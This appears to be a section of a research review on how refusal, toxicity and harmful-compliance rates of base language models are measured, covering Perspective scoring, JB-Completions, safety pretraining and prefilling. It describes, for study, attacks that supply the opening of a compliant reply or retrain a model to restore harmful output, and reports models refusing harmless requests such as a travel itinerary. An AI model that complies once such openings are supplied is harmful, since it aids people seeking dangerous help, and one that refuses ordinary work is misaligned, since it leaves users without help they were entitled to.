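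Even a checkpoint with no instruction data may have been trained on many questions with answers. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, including web pages rewritten as question-and-answer pairs. Each phase of pretraining drew on the same mixture in different proportions, so TrueBase, the checkpoint without instruction data, was very probably trained on such pairs too. Its training data had no instruction formatting in the usual sense, but TrueBase still differs from a model trained only on text that people posted.

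*It's All Training* (2026) describes an entirely synthetic pretraining corpus that includes instruction following and answer formats. A small model trained on it can answer multiple-choice questions straight away, while models of the same size trained on web text needed further training before they could produce a valid answer. Such a model hardly has a stage at which someone could test it as a base model in the older sense. Some developers go further and deliberately write refusals into the pretraining text, as in *Safety Pretraining*.

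Refusal rates for newer base models loosely fit this history. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from the finding that base models refuse and measured refusal rates for three such models on BeaverTails, a set of harmful queries. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports rates for three more on 200 harmful requests, asked plainly.

| Base model | Refusal rate | Measured in |
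|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48.0% | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.2% | Yu and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.6% | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 97.5% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Ministral | 29.5% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |

The Qwen 3.5 base model refused 96.0% of the time, about as often as the chat version of Llama 3.1. The paper's explanation, that developers now filter pretraining data or include safety examples in it, is plausible but untested there. The newer Qwen and Mistral models refused more than the older ones, as one would expect if pretraining data contains more and more assistant text. However, the two groups were given different requests, and all six models came out after ChatGPT, so release date alone explains little of the spread in refusal rates.

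One could isolate what midtraining adds by giving the same requests, in the same template, to Olmo 3's published checkpoints from before and after that stage.

Yu and colleagues also measured compliance on HarmBench, where the attack success rates of the same three base models were 48.4% for Llama, 32.7% for Qwen and 42.1% for Mistral. Llama, which refused most often on the other set, therefore complied most often on HarmBench. Differences between the sets may explain some of this, but a simpler explanation is that Llama stays on task more often, whether it refuses or complies. Mistral's low refusal rate would then reflect digressions as much as willingness to comply.

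### What one template and one sample can establish

Most of these rates come from a single prompt format, and the 2024 rates come from a single output per request. Let ρ be the chance that a randomly sampled output in a given template is a refusal, averaged over the requests. Sampling one output per request gives an unbiased estimate of ρ. For a fixed list of N requests, its standard error is at most 0.5/√N, which is 5 percentage points for 100 requests, so the estimate will usually fall within about 10 points of ρ. With five outputs per request, it will usually fall within about 4.5 points.

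Greedy decoding measures whether refusal is the model's most likely reply, not ρ. Suppose that for every request a model begins a refusal 40% of the time and each of two other replies 30% of the time. Greedy decoding would give a refusal rate of 100%, although ρ is 40%. If the refusal had 30% and one of the other replies 40%, the rate would be zero. If Pythia's 100% came from greedy decoding, as the main results did, it shows that refusal was the most likely path for every request, but it doesn't show how often a user sampling at random would get a reply other than a refusal.

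Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much such choices matter. They ran 440 unsafe requests through two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B v0.3, before and after retraining them on harmless instruction data, and used a classifier to measure the share of requests fulfilled. Some runs used greedy decoding (a temperature of 0) and others a temperature of 0.7, which lets the model pick less probable tokens. Five repeat runs of the same model at 0.7 gave visibly different scores, and the spread was larger after retraining. One retrained model scolded the user in one response to a request and produced the requested abuse in another.

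For the Llama-based models, the average harm score was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while temperature made no clear difference for Mistral. The widest gap was between models retrained on the same data with different random seeds, which scored from 0.73 to 0.82. That range reflects randomness in both training and decoding, so it overstates how much decoding alone changes a fixed model's score.

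In this paper, "base" means a model before the researchers retrained it. They describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the repositories they link to hold the pretrained releases. The direction of the findings should carry over to base models, but the figures may not, because it is not entirely clear which versions the researchers started from.

A system prompt changed Pythia's refusal rate by 87 points, compared with a few points of decoding noise, and drawing more samples in one template doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of template. A single template with one greedy output per request can therefore show that a base model sometimes refuses and, with a harmless control, that it refuses harmful requests more than others. The 2024 experiment established both. A single template can't establish a model's overall refusal rate, and results from different templates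 can't be used to rank models. Nor can a single template show that a model lacks the tendency to refuse, since Pythia looked almost like such a model in its plain template.

A more informative design would use five templates, five random draws and 200 requests, half of them harmless. That makes 5,000 short outputs per model, which a single graphics processor can generate for a small base model in well under a day. The judge would label whether each output is a refusal and, if so, the reason for it. The researcher would report the refusal rate for each template separately, since an average depends on which templates were included.

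## What do toxicity tests that only ask for a continuation measure?

Refusal rates vary so much between dialogue templates partly because the template has to get the model to answer at all. An older kind of test skips this step by giving the model the opening of a sentence, letting it continue, and having a classifier score the new text for rude or abusive language. Researchers have used this score, called continuation toxicity, to compare base models since 2020. The test suits base models well, but it doesn't measure whether they comply with harmful requests.

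### Half a sentence from the web

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) set out the procedure that most later work follows. They took a corpus of English web pages linked to on Reddit, split it into sentences, and scored each sentence with Perspective, the classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that GLaM's developers also used. Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1, and the team called a text toxic if it scored 0.5 or more.

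Only 2.1% of the documents in the corpus were toxic by that standard, so a simple random sample would have contained few toxic sentences. The team instead drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal bands of the toxicity scale, 100,000 in all. They split every sentence in half, used the first half as the opening, and scored the two halves separately.

About 22,000 of the openings were toxic and 77,000 were not. Half of the full sentences scored 0.5 or more, so at least a third of the non-toxic openings must be the first halves of toxic sentences. A model that continues those openings in the same style will often produce abusive text, so the non-toxic openings are a harder test than the same number of ordinary sentences would be.

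Each model then wrote 25 continuations of each opening, of up to 20 tokens each. The program drew every token at random from the most likely ones that together held 90% of the probability. Perspective scored each continuation without the opening.

### The worst of 25 tries

Gehman and colleagues summarised the scores in two ways. Let yᵢⱼ be the model's jth continuation of opening i, T(yᵢⱼ) its Perspective score, and N the number of openings. The expected maximum toxicity is the average, over openings, of the worst score among the 25 continuations:

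EMT = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ T(yᵢⱼ)

The toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic:

TP = (1/N) Σᵢ [maxⱼ T(yᵢⱼ) ≥ 0.5]

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. An invented example with four openings and only five continuations per opening shows how the two work.

| Opening | Scores of the continuations | Highest |
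|---|---|---|
| The referee walked over to the bench and | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.62, 0.04 | 0.62 |
| My grandmother's recipe for plum jam | 0.03, 0.07, 0.12, 0.05, 0.21 | 0.21 |
| What annoyed me most about the driver was | 0.55, 0.68, 0.40, 0.66, 0.13 | 0.68 |
| The library opens at nine on | 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.09, 0.06 | 0.09 |

The expected maximum toxicity is the average of the last column, 0.40. Two of the four openings had at least one toxic continuation, so the toxicity probability is 0.50, even though only four of the 20 continuations (20%) were toxic. Some benchmarks also report that last figure as the toxic fraction.

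GPT-3's toxicity probability was 0.87 after toxic openings and 0.50 after non-toxic ones, and its expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 and 0.52, respectively. The 0.50 means that about half of the non-toxic openings drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, not that half of the continuations were toxic. If every non-toxic opening had the same chance q of drawing a toxic continuation on each try, then 1 − (1 − q)²⁵ = 0.50, so q is about 2.7%. The same calculation gives 7.8% for toxic openings. Real openings differ from one another, so the true average shares are higher than these figures, but the size of the difference can't be calculated from the toxicity probability alone.

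Both metrics also rise with the number of tries. GPT-2, OpenAI's earlier and much smaller base model, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 tries and 0.65 over 100 when given no opening. A rate from 25 tries therefore can't be compared with a rate from five tries or one.

### Why the test suits a base model

These tests ask a base model to do what it was trained to do, which is continue text. The model has no instruction to misunderstand, and a change of subject is as legitimate a continuation as any other. The tests therefore avoid the off-task outputs that distort attack success rates, except for empty continuations, which need a rule such as the one GLaM's developers adopted. The experimenter also doesn't have to choose a template. The result still depends on the prompts, but it is an average over some 100,000 contexts that people really wrote, instead of one or two that a researcher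 made up.

The context still strongly affects how toxic the continuation is. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 openings for which all five unmodified models they tested produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. These openings tended to be toxic themselves or, if innocuous, to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase, such as "full of".

One of the five models was CTRL, which takes a control token for the kind of text to write, here set to Wikipedia. With no opening, its expected maximum toxicity was well below that of the others. Its toxicity probability was 0.82 after toxic web openings and 0.44 after non-toxic ones, not far from GPT-3's. One would expect this difference from a model without a fixed speaker.

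The continuation test therefore estimates how often a model writes something rude when it continues a sentence someone else wrote. Gehman and colleagues had autocomplete systems in mind, and the estimate is directly useful for those systems.

### Rudeness is different from help

Perspective's developers define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Help with a harmful act needn't be any of those things, so an accurate answer to a dangerous question would score close to zero if its tone were neutral. Swearing about a flat tyre would score high, even though it doesn't help anyone do harm.

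Running the classifier on answers to harmful requests wouldn't fix this, because a polite refusal, an off-topic list of questions and a calm, usable answer would all get low scores. The content judges described earlier do separate the usable answer from the other two. Perspective also scores threats, insults, profanity, attacks on identity and other attributes, but none of these scores measures whether a text gives instructions.

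Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, warned that toxicity covers only one of the harms a language model can do and misses others, such as stereotypes that appear only across many samples. Many researchers have nonetheless used toxicity scores as a general measure of safety. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found 61 that use it to evaluate language models. They consider it most problematic when researchers use the toxicity score to answer a question about safety, hate speech or incivility and never mention the mismatch.

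The mismatch matters especially for base models because a developer can lower continuation toxicity by cleaning the pretraining data. Welbl and colleagues trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter base model on a large web corpus after using Perspective to remove documents above a chosen toxicity score. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents and cut the toxicity probability from 0.87 to 0.41 after toxic openings and from 0.44 to 0.17 after non-toxic ones.

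Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic, so the improvement was real. But a dry technical manual would presumably pass such a filter, and a model can learn from manuals like that how to do dangerous things. A base model may score low on toxicity because its training data contained fewer hostile exchanges. A low score therefore gives little reason to expect the model to be less useful to someone who wants harmful help.

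### How far people agree with the classifier

RealToxicityPrompts reports a check of Perspective in which three of its researchers judged two samples of 100 texts by hand. They agreed with Perspective's labels on 88% of web documents but only 80% of texts written by GPT-2, and the correlation between their judgements and its scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Welbl and colleagues point out that the classifier was trained on comments from online discussions, and that language model output is outside this training domain.

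Welbl and colleagues also had people rate 300 continuations from each model, with at least three raters per text. Average human ratings rose and fell with average Perspective scores across the models, which supports using the classifier to compare large groups of outputs. Perspective was less reliable on individual texts from the cleaned-up models, where raters often disagreed with high scores. This is probably because toxic outputs had become rare, so false alarms made up a larger share of what the classifier flagged. The raters also disagreed with each other, and their agreement on the unfiltered model's texts was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

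The 20-token limit also causes errors, because it often leaves too little context to judge and can cut a word such as "assembly" to "ass". Welbl and colleagues repeated the automatic tests with longer samples, dropping unfinished sentences, and got broadly similar results. The automatic scores tended to agree better with the human raters as the samples got longer.

The sources also conflict over what a score of 0.5 means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a 50% probability that the text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a set of texts of which half were toxic, a mixture that no real corpus resembles. If the scores are accurate on that balanced set, and a fraction π of the texts in some other collection is toxic, then a score of s there implies a probability of

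sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

provided that toxic texts look the same in both places. With one text in 20 toxic, a score of 0.5 implies only a 5% chance, and a score of 0.9 a 32% chance. On this reading, the threshold of 0.5 will flag many harmless texts whenever a model is mostly polite. A cut-off of 0.5 can still rank models, but nobody should quote the resulting percentage as the share of outputs that people would find toxic.

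Some of the errors follow a pattern, so they don't average out. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic only because it names an identity. Gehman and colleagues found that toxicity scores rose with the likelihood that a text was in African American English, with a correlation of 0.16 for the openings and 0.21 for the human-written second halves. Hartmann and colleagues report that the classifier systematically misses veiled hate speech, which relies more on background knowledge than on slurs.

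Perspective's scores are also distorted in other languages. *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that it rates German text as significantly more toxic than text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite another case, in which an abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi while the same insult scored 0.97 in English.

These patterns can bias a comparison between two base models. If one model's pretraining text included more African American English, or more writing by gay people about their own lives, its continuations will tend to get higher toxicity scores without being more abusive. Filtering the pretraining text with Perspective makes the problem harder to see, because the filter removes some of that writing along with the abuse, and the same classifier then gives the resulting model a better score. Hartmann and colleagues describe this as circular, since the check can't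 detect what the filter took out. Welbl and colleagues found that their filtered models became worse at modelling text by and about marginalised groups.

### The scores change when the text doesn't

Jigsaw has retrained Perspective over the years, often without telling its users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings in February 2023. The number of toxic openings fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper reports 49%. The number of full sentences in the most toxic band fell from 25,000 in 2020 to about 5,200.

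They then rescored stored outputs from 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of the models, and 24 moved in the ranking. One of OpenAI's models rose from 35th place to 23rd. In another case, the expected maximum toxicity of a toxicity-reduction method that had appeared only months earlier fell from 33.2% to 23.6%.

Using new scores for the continuations while keeping the 2020 labels for the openings also makes models look less toxic than they are. When Pozzobon and colleagues updated both, the toxicity rates of the original models went up, especially after toxic openings. Much of this increase probably comes from regrouping the openings, since about 10,000 of them moved from the toxic group to the non-toxic one. These were milder than the openings that stayed in the toxic group and harsher than those already in the non-toxic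 group, so moving them can raise the average rate in both.

GPT-3's figures of 0.87 and 0.50 therefore come from one version of the classifier in 2020. They show that base models of the time readily produced toxic text, but they can't be used as a baseline for a model tested today.

### Two studies from 2026

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared base models with the instruct models built on them, which count as chat models in this report. The openings came from DecodingTrust, a benchmark with one set of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and another set that don't. Perspective scored the outputs.

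| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic openings | Toxicity probability, non-toxic openings | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic / non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.75% | 20.33% | 0.84 / 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 62.79% | 2.58% | 0.56 / 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.50% | 21.67% | 0.86 / 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 79.26% | 4.67% | 0.66 / 0.19 |

Both instruct models were clearly less toxic than their base versions, but they still continued most toxic openings with toxic text. The meaning of the percentages is less clear. The paper describes the toxicity probability as an average score over several outputs and the expected maximum as the highest score a model could reach. These descriptions can't both be right, because an average of 0.99 can't exceed a maximum of 0.84. The numbers fit the 2020 definitions, so the team most likely used the usual metrics and described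 them wrongly.

The paper doesn't give the number of continuations per opening, and a count of 25 would produce much higher probabilities than a count of five. It also doesn't specify whether the instruct models received the openings in their chat format. If they did, they were replying to a user who had sent half an insult while the base models were finishing the insult, and part of the gap would come from that difference in task. In one of the printed examples, the model completes an insult and then declines to continue in that kind of language, so an output can contain a refusal and still count as toxic.

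The base models' 20% after non-toxic openings is lower than GPT-3's 50%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that base models have improved, because the openings and the classifier version also changed, and the number of tries may have changed too.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) retested the smallest GPT-2 on the original openings. They generated one continuation of up to 20 tokens per opening, and 4.2% of the continuations scored above 0.5. In 2020, the same model had a toxicity probability of 0.48 after non-toxic openings, which looks much higher.

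The two results may not differ at all. An average chance of 4.2% on each try would give a toxicity probability of at most 66% over 25 tries, and a probability of 48% requires an average chance of at least 2.6%. The results are therefore compatible, although changes in Perspective prevent a precise check. The replication used only part of the dataset and doesn't state how many openings it covered. Its findings describe the openings as non-toxic, but its methods describe slices of a dataset that also contains toxic ones.

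The same team tested DExperts, a method that steers a model while it writes. Two copies of GPT-2 take part, an "expert" retrained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" retrained on toxic ones. At each step the program adjusts the base model's probability for every possible next token x:

P(x) ∝ P_base(x) × (P_expert(x) / P_anti(x))^α

With α set to 1.5, no continuation scored above 0.5. The steered runs also used a penalty on repeated words that isn't listed in the baseline settings, so steering may not be the only cause of this result. Generation took 2.0 seconds instead of 0.2.

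On prompts from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements that insult minority groups without using slurs, 1.5% of the steered continuations scored above 0.5. The team took this as a sign that steering works less well on veiled hate, but they didn't report an unsteered run on those prompts, and they allowed 30 tokens instead of 20, so the test may simply be harder. The 1.5% is also probably too low, because Perspective is weak at detecting veiled hate.

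DExperts steers the base model's output without changing its weights, so anyone who downloads GPT-2 can run it without DExperts and get the same toxic continuations as before.

### After Perspective closes

The Perspective service will end on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It has not named a successor and refers only to "various tools" that Perspective inspired. Discourse, which makes forum software, used to support Perspective through a plugin. Its staff now recommend another Discourse plugin that uses general language models.

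Hartmann and colleagues assess the main candidates for research use. Detoxify, the most common open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, while Perspective covers 18. OpenAI's free moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and the model behind it can change without a new name, a problem that Pozzobon and colleagues documented. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take their definition of harmful content from a written prompt. Researchers can keep a fixed copy of the weights, but two teams that use different prompts will measure different things. None of the candidates combines a fixed, citable version with a clear statement of what it measures.

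Hartmann and colleagues are releasing Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can still study old results. The archive records how Perspective rated those texts, but it can't be used to score a new base model's output. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers.

GPT-3's continuations from 2020 are public, so researchers can make a sound comparison between it and a new base model. They can run one fixed classifier over both models' outputs and the openings, and report the classifier's version, the threshold and the number of tries.

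## Can a harmful request be rewritten as text for the model to continue?

Toxicity tests give a base model a task it can do, which is to continue a text, but they score rudeness. A completion-framed prompt uses the same task to test for harmful help. It rewrites a harmful request as the opening of a text that would contain the answer. The model continues the text, and a judge decides whether the continuation supplies what the request asked for. This should reduce off-task outputs, but the prompt also does part of the task for the model, which changes what the score means.

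### From a question to an opening

Take the mildly antisocial question "How do I leave a dull dinner party early?" Typed alone into a base model, it may draw more questions about dinner parties. A tester could rewrite it as "The easiest way to leave a dull dinner party early is to". The model might then continue in any of these ways (all invented):

- "tell your host when you arrive that you have an early train, and stand up as soon as the plates go."
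- "do something you'll regret. Your host has been cooking since noon."
- "be my uncle Ray, who fell asleep in the soup and missed the whole argument."

The first continuation is a usable answer. The second expresses disapproval and the third digresses. Both are good continuations, but neither helps anyone leave. The disapproving one isn't quite a refusal, because nobody in the text has asked the speaker for anything. A judge that checks for the requested content will label both safe.

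The rewriting supplies the first words of the answer and implies a speaker who is willing to give it. Write r for the request and o for the opening. The chance that a model, given only the question, answers by way of that opening is

P(o | r) × P(answer | r, o)

A completion test supplies the opening of a compliant answer, so it measures roughly how often the model finishes such an answer usefully once it has begun. Suppose that a model given only the question would start with that opening 5% of the time, and would then finish usefully 40% of the time. Asking the question alone would produce a useful answer in this way in 2% of outputs, while the completion test would give a rate of 40%. The 2% applies to someone who types the question once and gives up, and the 40% to someone who also writes the opening.

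Supplying the start of a compliant reply can make even a model with safety training much more likely to comply. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a small chat model 330 harmful requests, each followed by the first 20 characters of a compliant reply. Their judge classified 64% of the outputs as compliant, while the same model's ASR on plain requests was close to zero. The plain requests came from other test sets, so the gap only roughly measures the effect of the 20 characters.

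### The JB-Completions test

*Safety Pretraining* introduced JB-Completions, the completion test that later papers have reused. Its prompts are existing harmful requests rewritten as text for the model to continue, and they can be downloaded from the project page. The HarmBench classifier judges the completions under slightly modified rules that don't count text as harmful if it only discusses or reacts to the harmful behaviour.

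The printed instructions to the judge have places for the behaviour and the generated text, but not for the opening. If a tester gives the judge only the generated text, a continuation that finishes a sentence can look vaguer than it is. If the tester includes the opening, the judge also reads text that the model didn't write.

The developers used the test to compare base models with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained the standard model on an ordinary mixture of web pages, code and mathematics. For the safety-pretrained model, they scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and had a language model rewrite the unsafe ones. It rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 to explain the risks of what they described. It turned those scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker refuses, and then into articles with a moral lesson. The developers also inserted a special tag at random points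 in unsafe text so that the safety-pretrained model would learn to expect the tag near such text.

SafeBeam uses that tag to filter text as the model generates it. It keeps several candidate continuations going at once. At each step it checks how likely the tag is to come next in each candidate, discards the half where the tag is most likely, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

On JB-Completions, the standard base model had an ASR of 44% and the safety-pretrained one 11%. Safety pretraining lowered the rate substantially both with and without SafeBeam, but it's unclear from the discussion whether the 11% was measured with SafeBeam. This matters for a base model because SafeBeam is part of the software that runs the model, and anyone with the weights can use different software.

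The 44% and 11% figures measure what base models write after a harmful opening. The paper's abstract gives a different pair, 38.8% and 8.4%, which measure how well a chat model's safety training survives further harmless training. For those figures, the developers first tuned both models to follow instructions, with some safety data, and every model's ASR fell to nearly zero. They then trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the standard model's ASR rose sharply. The tests at that stage used ordinary harmful requests from four benchmarks.

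### When the safety data arrives

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reused JB-Completions on a new set of base models. All five researchers had worked on the earlier paper. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the altered data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Before introducing it, they trained each model only on documents rated safe.

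Instead of taking a single greedy output, the team sampled each token from the ten most probable, stopped after 256 tokens, and repeated this five times to plot the average and spread. With ordinary sampling, the base models that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model that read only safe documents was the least safe. With SafeBeam, the model that had the altered data and tags from the start did best. The team charts the base-model rates without giving exact numbers, so the ranking is the main result.

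*Safety Pretraining* also found a poor result for safe-only data at the later stage, after the mathematics training, although a model trained on cleaner text might be expected to write cleaner text. Restricting the web data to the safest documents raised the ASR from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten documents brought it down to 33.6%, the refusal dialogues to 25.1% and the moral articles to 20.0%. The developers' explanation is that a model which has never read unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. A simpler version of this applies to a completion test. A model learns to write warnings from documents that follow a dangerous subject with a warning, and a corpus without dangerous subjects has fewer of these documents.

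Sam and colleagues acknowledge that switching earlier also exposes a model to more synthetic text and more refusals. They point out that the models with the most altered data weren't consistently the safest, so quantity alone can't explain the ranking.

### Two baselines, 44% and 9.89%

Li and colleagues changed the pretraining data in a different way. They cut each document into segments of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier label each segment as safe or unsafe. They inserted each label after its segment and added an end-of-document marker after each unsafe label, so that the model would learn to stop there. A variant also included a hint of about 15 words about the content of the next segment. They trained base models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and tested them on JB-Completions.

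| Base model | ASR on JB-Completions | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44% | *Safety Pretraining* |
| Safety pretraining | 11% | *Safety Pretraining* |
| Standard pretraining | 9.89% | Li and colleagues |
| Safety labels in the text | 2.92% | Li and colleagues |
| Safety labels and hints | 1.01% | Li and colleagues |

The two untreated models' results differ by a factor of 4.4, which is more than the fourfold improvement that the first paper credits to safety pretraining. Yet the models have the same architecture and number of parameters, and both teams used the same test and training software. If the table were read as a single ranking, the second team's untreated model would appear safer than the first team's specially treated one.

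The first team's model also comes from a project that trained on about six times as many tokens, with a corpus that included code, mathematics and synthetic text as well as FineWeb-Edu. A shorter training run is a more likely explanation for the lower score than cleaner data, since safe-only training made models worse in the experiments on timing. After instruction tuning, Li and colleagues' standard model averaged 47.6% on six tests of knowledge and common sense, against 51.7% for the safety-pretrained model from the earlier project. A weaker model drifts into incoherent text more often, and the judge labels that text safe.

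The two teams may also have used different judges. The second team doesn't name the one it used for its base-model figures. For its attacks on chat models, it used GPT-5.4-mini with lenient instructions to count as harmful any vague or very short text, and any discussion of the behaviour without a firm refusal. If it used those instructions here too, the stricter HarmBench rules would probably have put its baseline below 9.89%, widening the gap. Settings such as the length of the continuation may also account for some of the gap.

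The published figures aren't enough to determine how much each cause contributes to the gap. Even papers by overlapping teams report different scores for their most similar models. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, Sam and colleagues' early-start model scored 12.7%, while its closest match in *Safety Pretraining* scored 33.3%.

Only comparisons within a paper are therefore sound. The fall is by a factor of 4 in the first paper and by factors of 3.4 and 9.8 in the second. These factors can't be used to rank the methods either, because the baselines are so different. A later team could compare the methods directly by running older models through its own script. Li and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models from both projects, and all of them scored near zero on JB-Completions, but their base-model figures cover only models they had trained themselves.

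### Keeping the request as a request

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, tested base models without rewriting the requests. They used nine public sets of direct harmful requests and jailbreaks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Their method adds a stage after pretraining in which the base model writes documents and reasoning for a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts, a second model filters them, and the base model trains on the remaining text, about 200 million tokens. The table gives average ASR and average utility, their term for scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

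| Base model | ASR before | ASR after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 30.4% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.1% | 6.6% | 47.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.4% | 4.9% | 70.3% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.3% | 10.1% | 23.6% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.4% | 5.9% | 24.9% | 47.8% |

These rates aren't comparable to the 44%. With a direct request, the model has to begin the answer itself, so the test measures whether it starts to comply as well as whether it can continue. Direct requests also bring back the off-task problem. The smallest Qwen3 model did badly on ordinary tasks before the extra training, and its 30.4% probably includes many requests that it failed to address.

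The reasoning examples were in the chat template, so the extra training also taught the models the dialogue format, while the original models had less training in that format or none. This difference could explain much of the rise in utility, but it can't easily explain the fall in ASR, because more training in answering should raise compliance if nothing else changes.

Zhao and colleagues ran a version of this control on the 4B model, varying the share of harmful prompts in the training data while keeping its size fixed. With only harmless prompts, the ASR stayed high, which shows that the new format didn't lower it. With only harmful prompts, the ASR fell to zero, but the model refused far more harmless requests and its utility dropped. This shows that a model can reach an ASR of zero by refusing indiscriminately. They settled on making a quarter of the prompts harmful.

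### What a low completion score can mean

A base model may score low on a completion test because it writes less well, doesn't know the harmful material, or has learned to produce disapproving text. Each explanation needs its own control, and none of the papers that used JB-Completions reports all of these controls for its base models.

Testing a model on a matched set of harmless openings would show whether it writes badly in general, but the papers report scores on general benchmarks instead. In *Safety Pretraining*, the model trained on ordinary data averaged 42.8% and the one trained with all the rewritten text, refusals and moral text averaged 42.9%, so safety pretraining didn't make the model worse at those tests. But most of the tests ask the model to choose between given answers, which requires much less than writing a coherent page. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options,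 the two models scored 27.4% and 28.8%, and guessing would give 25%. Models this weak seldom know enough to give expert help, so many of the continuations that the judge accepted were probably poor.

The evidence on missing knowledge is somewhat better. Sam and colleagues' models scored 12.7%, 10.0%, 5.8% and 6.0% on TriviaQA, in order from the earliest switch to no switch. The model that switched after 60% scored almost the same as the model that never switched, but it was among the safest on JB-Completions, while the model that never switched was the least safe. General knowledge can't explain that difference, although trivia questions are a weak test of what a model knows about dangerous subjects.

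Retraining is a more direct check, because if a short run of further training brings the harmful output back, the model probably had most of the knowledge already. Li and colleagues tried this with the chat version of their model that reads safety labels. They trained it on harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested it on a separate set. The ASR was 79.5%, or 7.0% with two protective measures that only a company controlling the training and the software can enforce. Because the judge was lenient, 79.5% is an upper estimate of useful help, and one of the successes that the team prints is too generic to help anybody. Still, the low scores before this training didn't come from an inability to write such text.

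The same team built an artificial setting to see what missing knowledge looks like. They invented thousands of drugs and outcomes, some of the outcomes harmful, and trained very small models on text about which drug causes what. A question counted as harmful if it asked which drug would cause a harmful outcome. When they removed every sentence that led from a harmful outcome back to a drug, the model, given the start of its reply, still answered 31% of the harmful questions, because it had read the same facts stated from drug to outcome. Removing every mention of harmful outcomes brought the rate close to zero, but in this setting the loss of knowledge was also visible in accuracy on safe questions, which fell from 73% to 54%.

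Learned disapproval is harder to assess, because the researchers would have to sort the safe continuations by type. The researchers did measure refusals of harmless requests. *Safety Pretraining* found no increase on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, and Sam and colleagues found that the earlier switches slightly increased compliance with everyday requests. Li and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned model from the first project did worse, following 13% of precise instructions against 27% for their own standard model. It refused to write a Japanese travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate for the trip. All of these tests used requests, so they don't show how often a base model turns a harmless opening into a lecture.

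Li and colleagues also report, for their attacks on chat models, both the share of outputs without a refusal phrase and the share that comply. They explain that small models often neither refuse nor comply. With one attack, 90% of the standard model's outputs contained no refusal and only 21% complied, so at least two-thirds of the outputs did neither. They give only one figure for JB-Completions, though reporting both rates would have helped sort the base-model outputs.

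With their method, the model may also stop partway through a harmful text. The unsafe label comes only after a segment, so the model can write several dozen words of the text before the label and the end marker appear. A judge that ignores very short text may rate that output safe. The 2.92% may therefore include continuations that started to comply, and the rate would depend on the software stopping when the model produces the end marker.

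A harmless control would take little work and could change how the results are interpreted. Suppose the standard model in the first project usefully completed 70 of 100 harmless openings. Its 44% rate on harmful openings would be 0.63 of its harmless rate. If the safety-pretrained model completed 65 harmless openings, its 11% would be 0.17 of its harmless rate, and the training would have made it much more selective. If it completed only 18, the ratio would be 0.61, and nearly all of the fall from 44% to 11% would reflect a reduced ability to continue any opening.

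## Why do a few worked examples make a base model answer?

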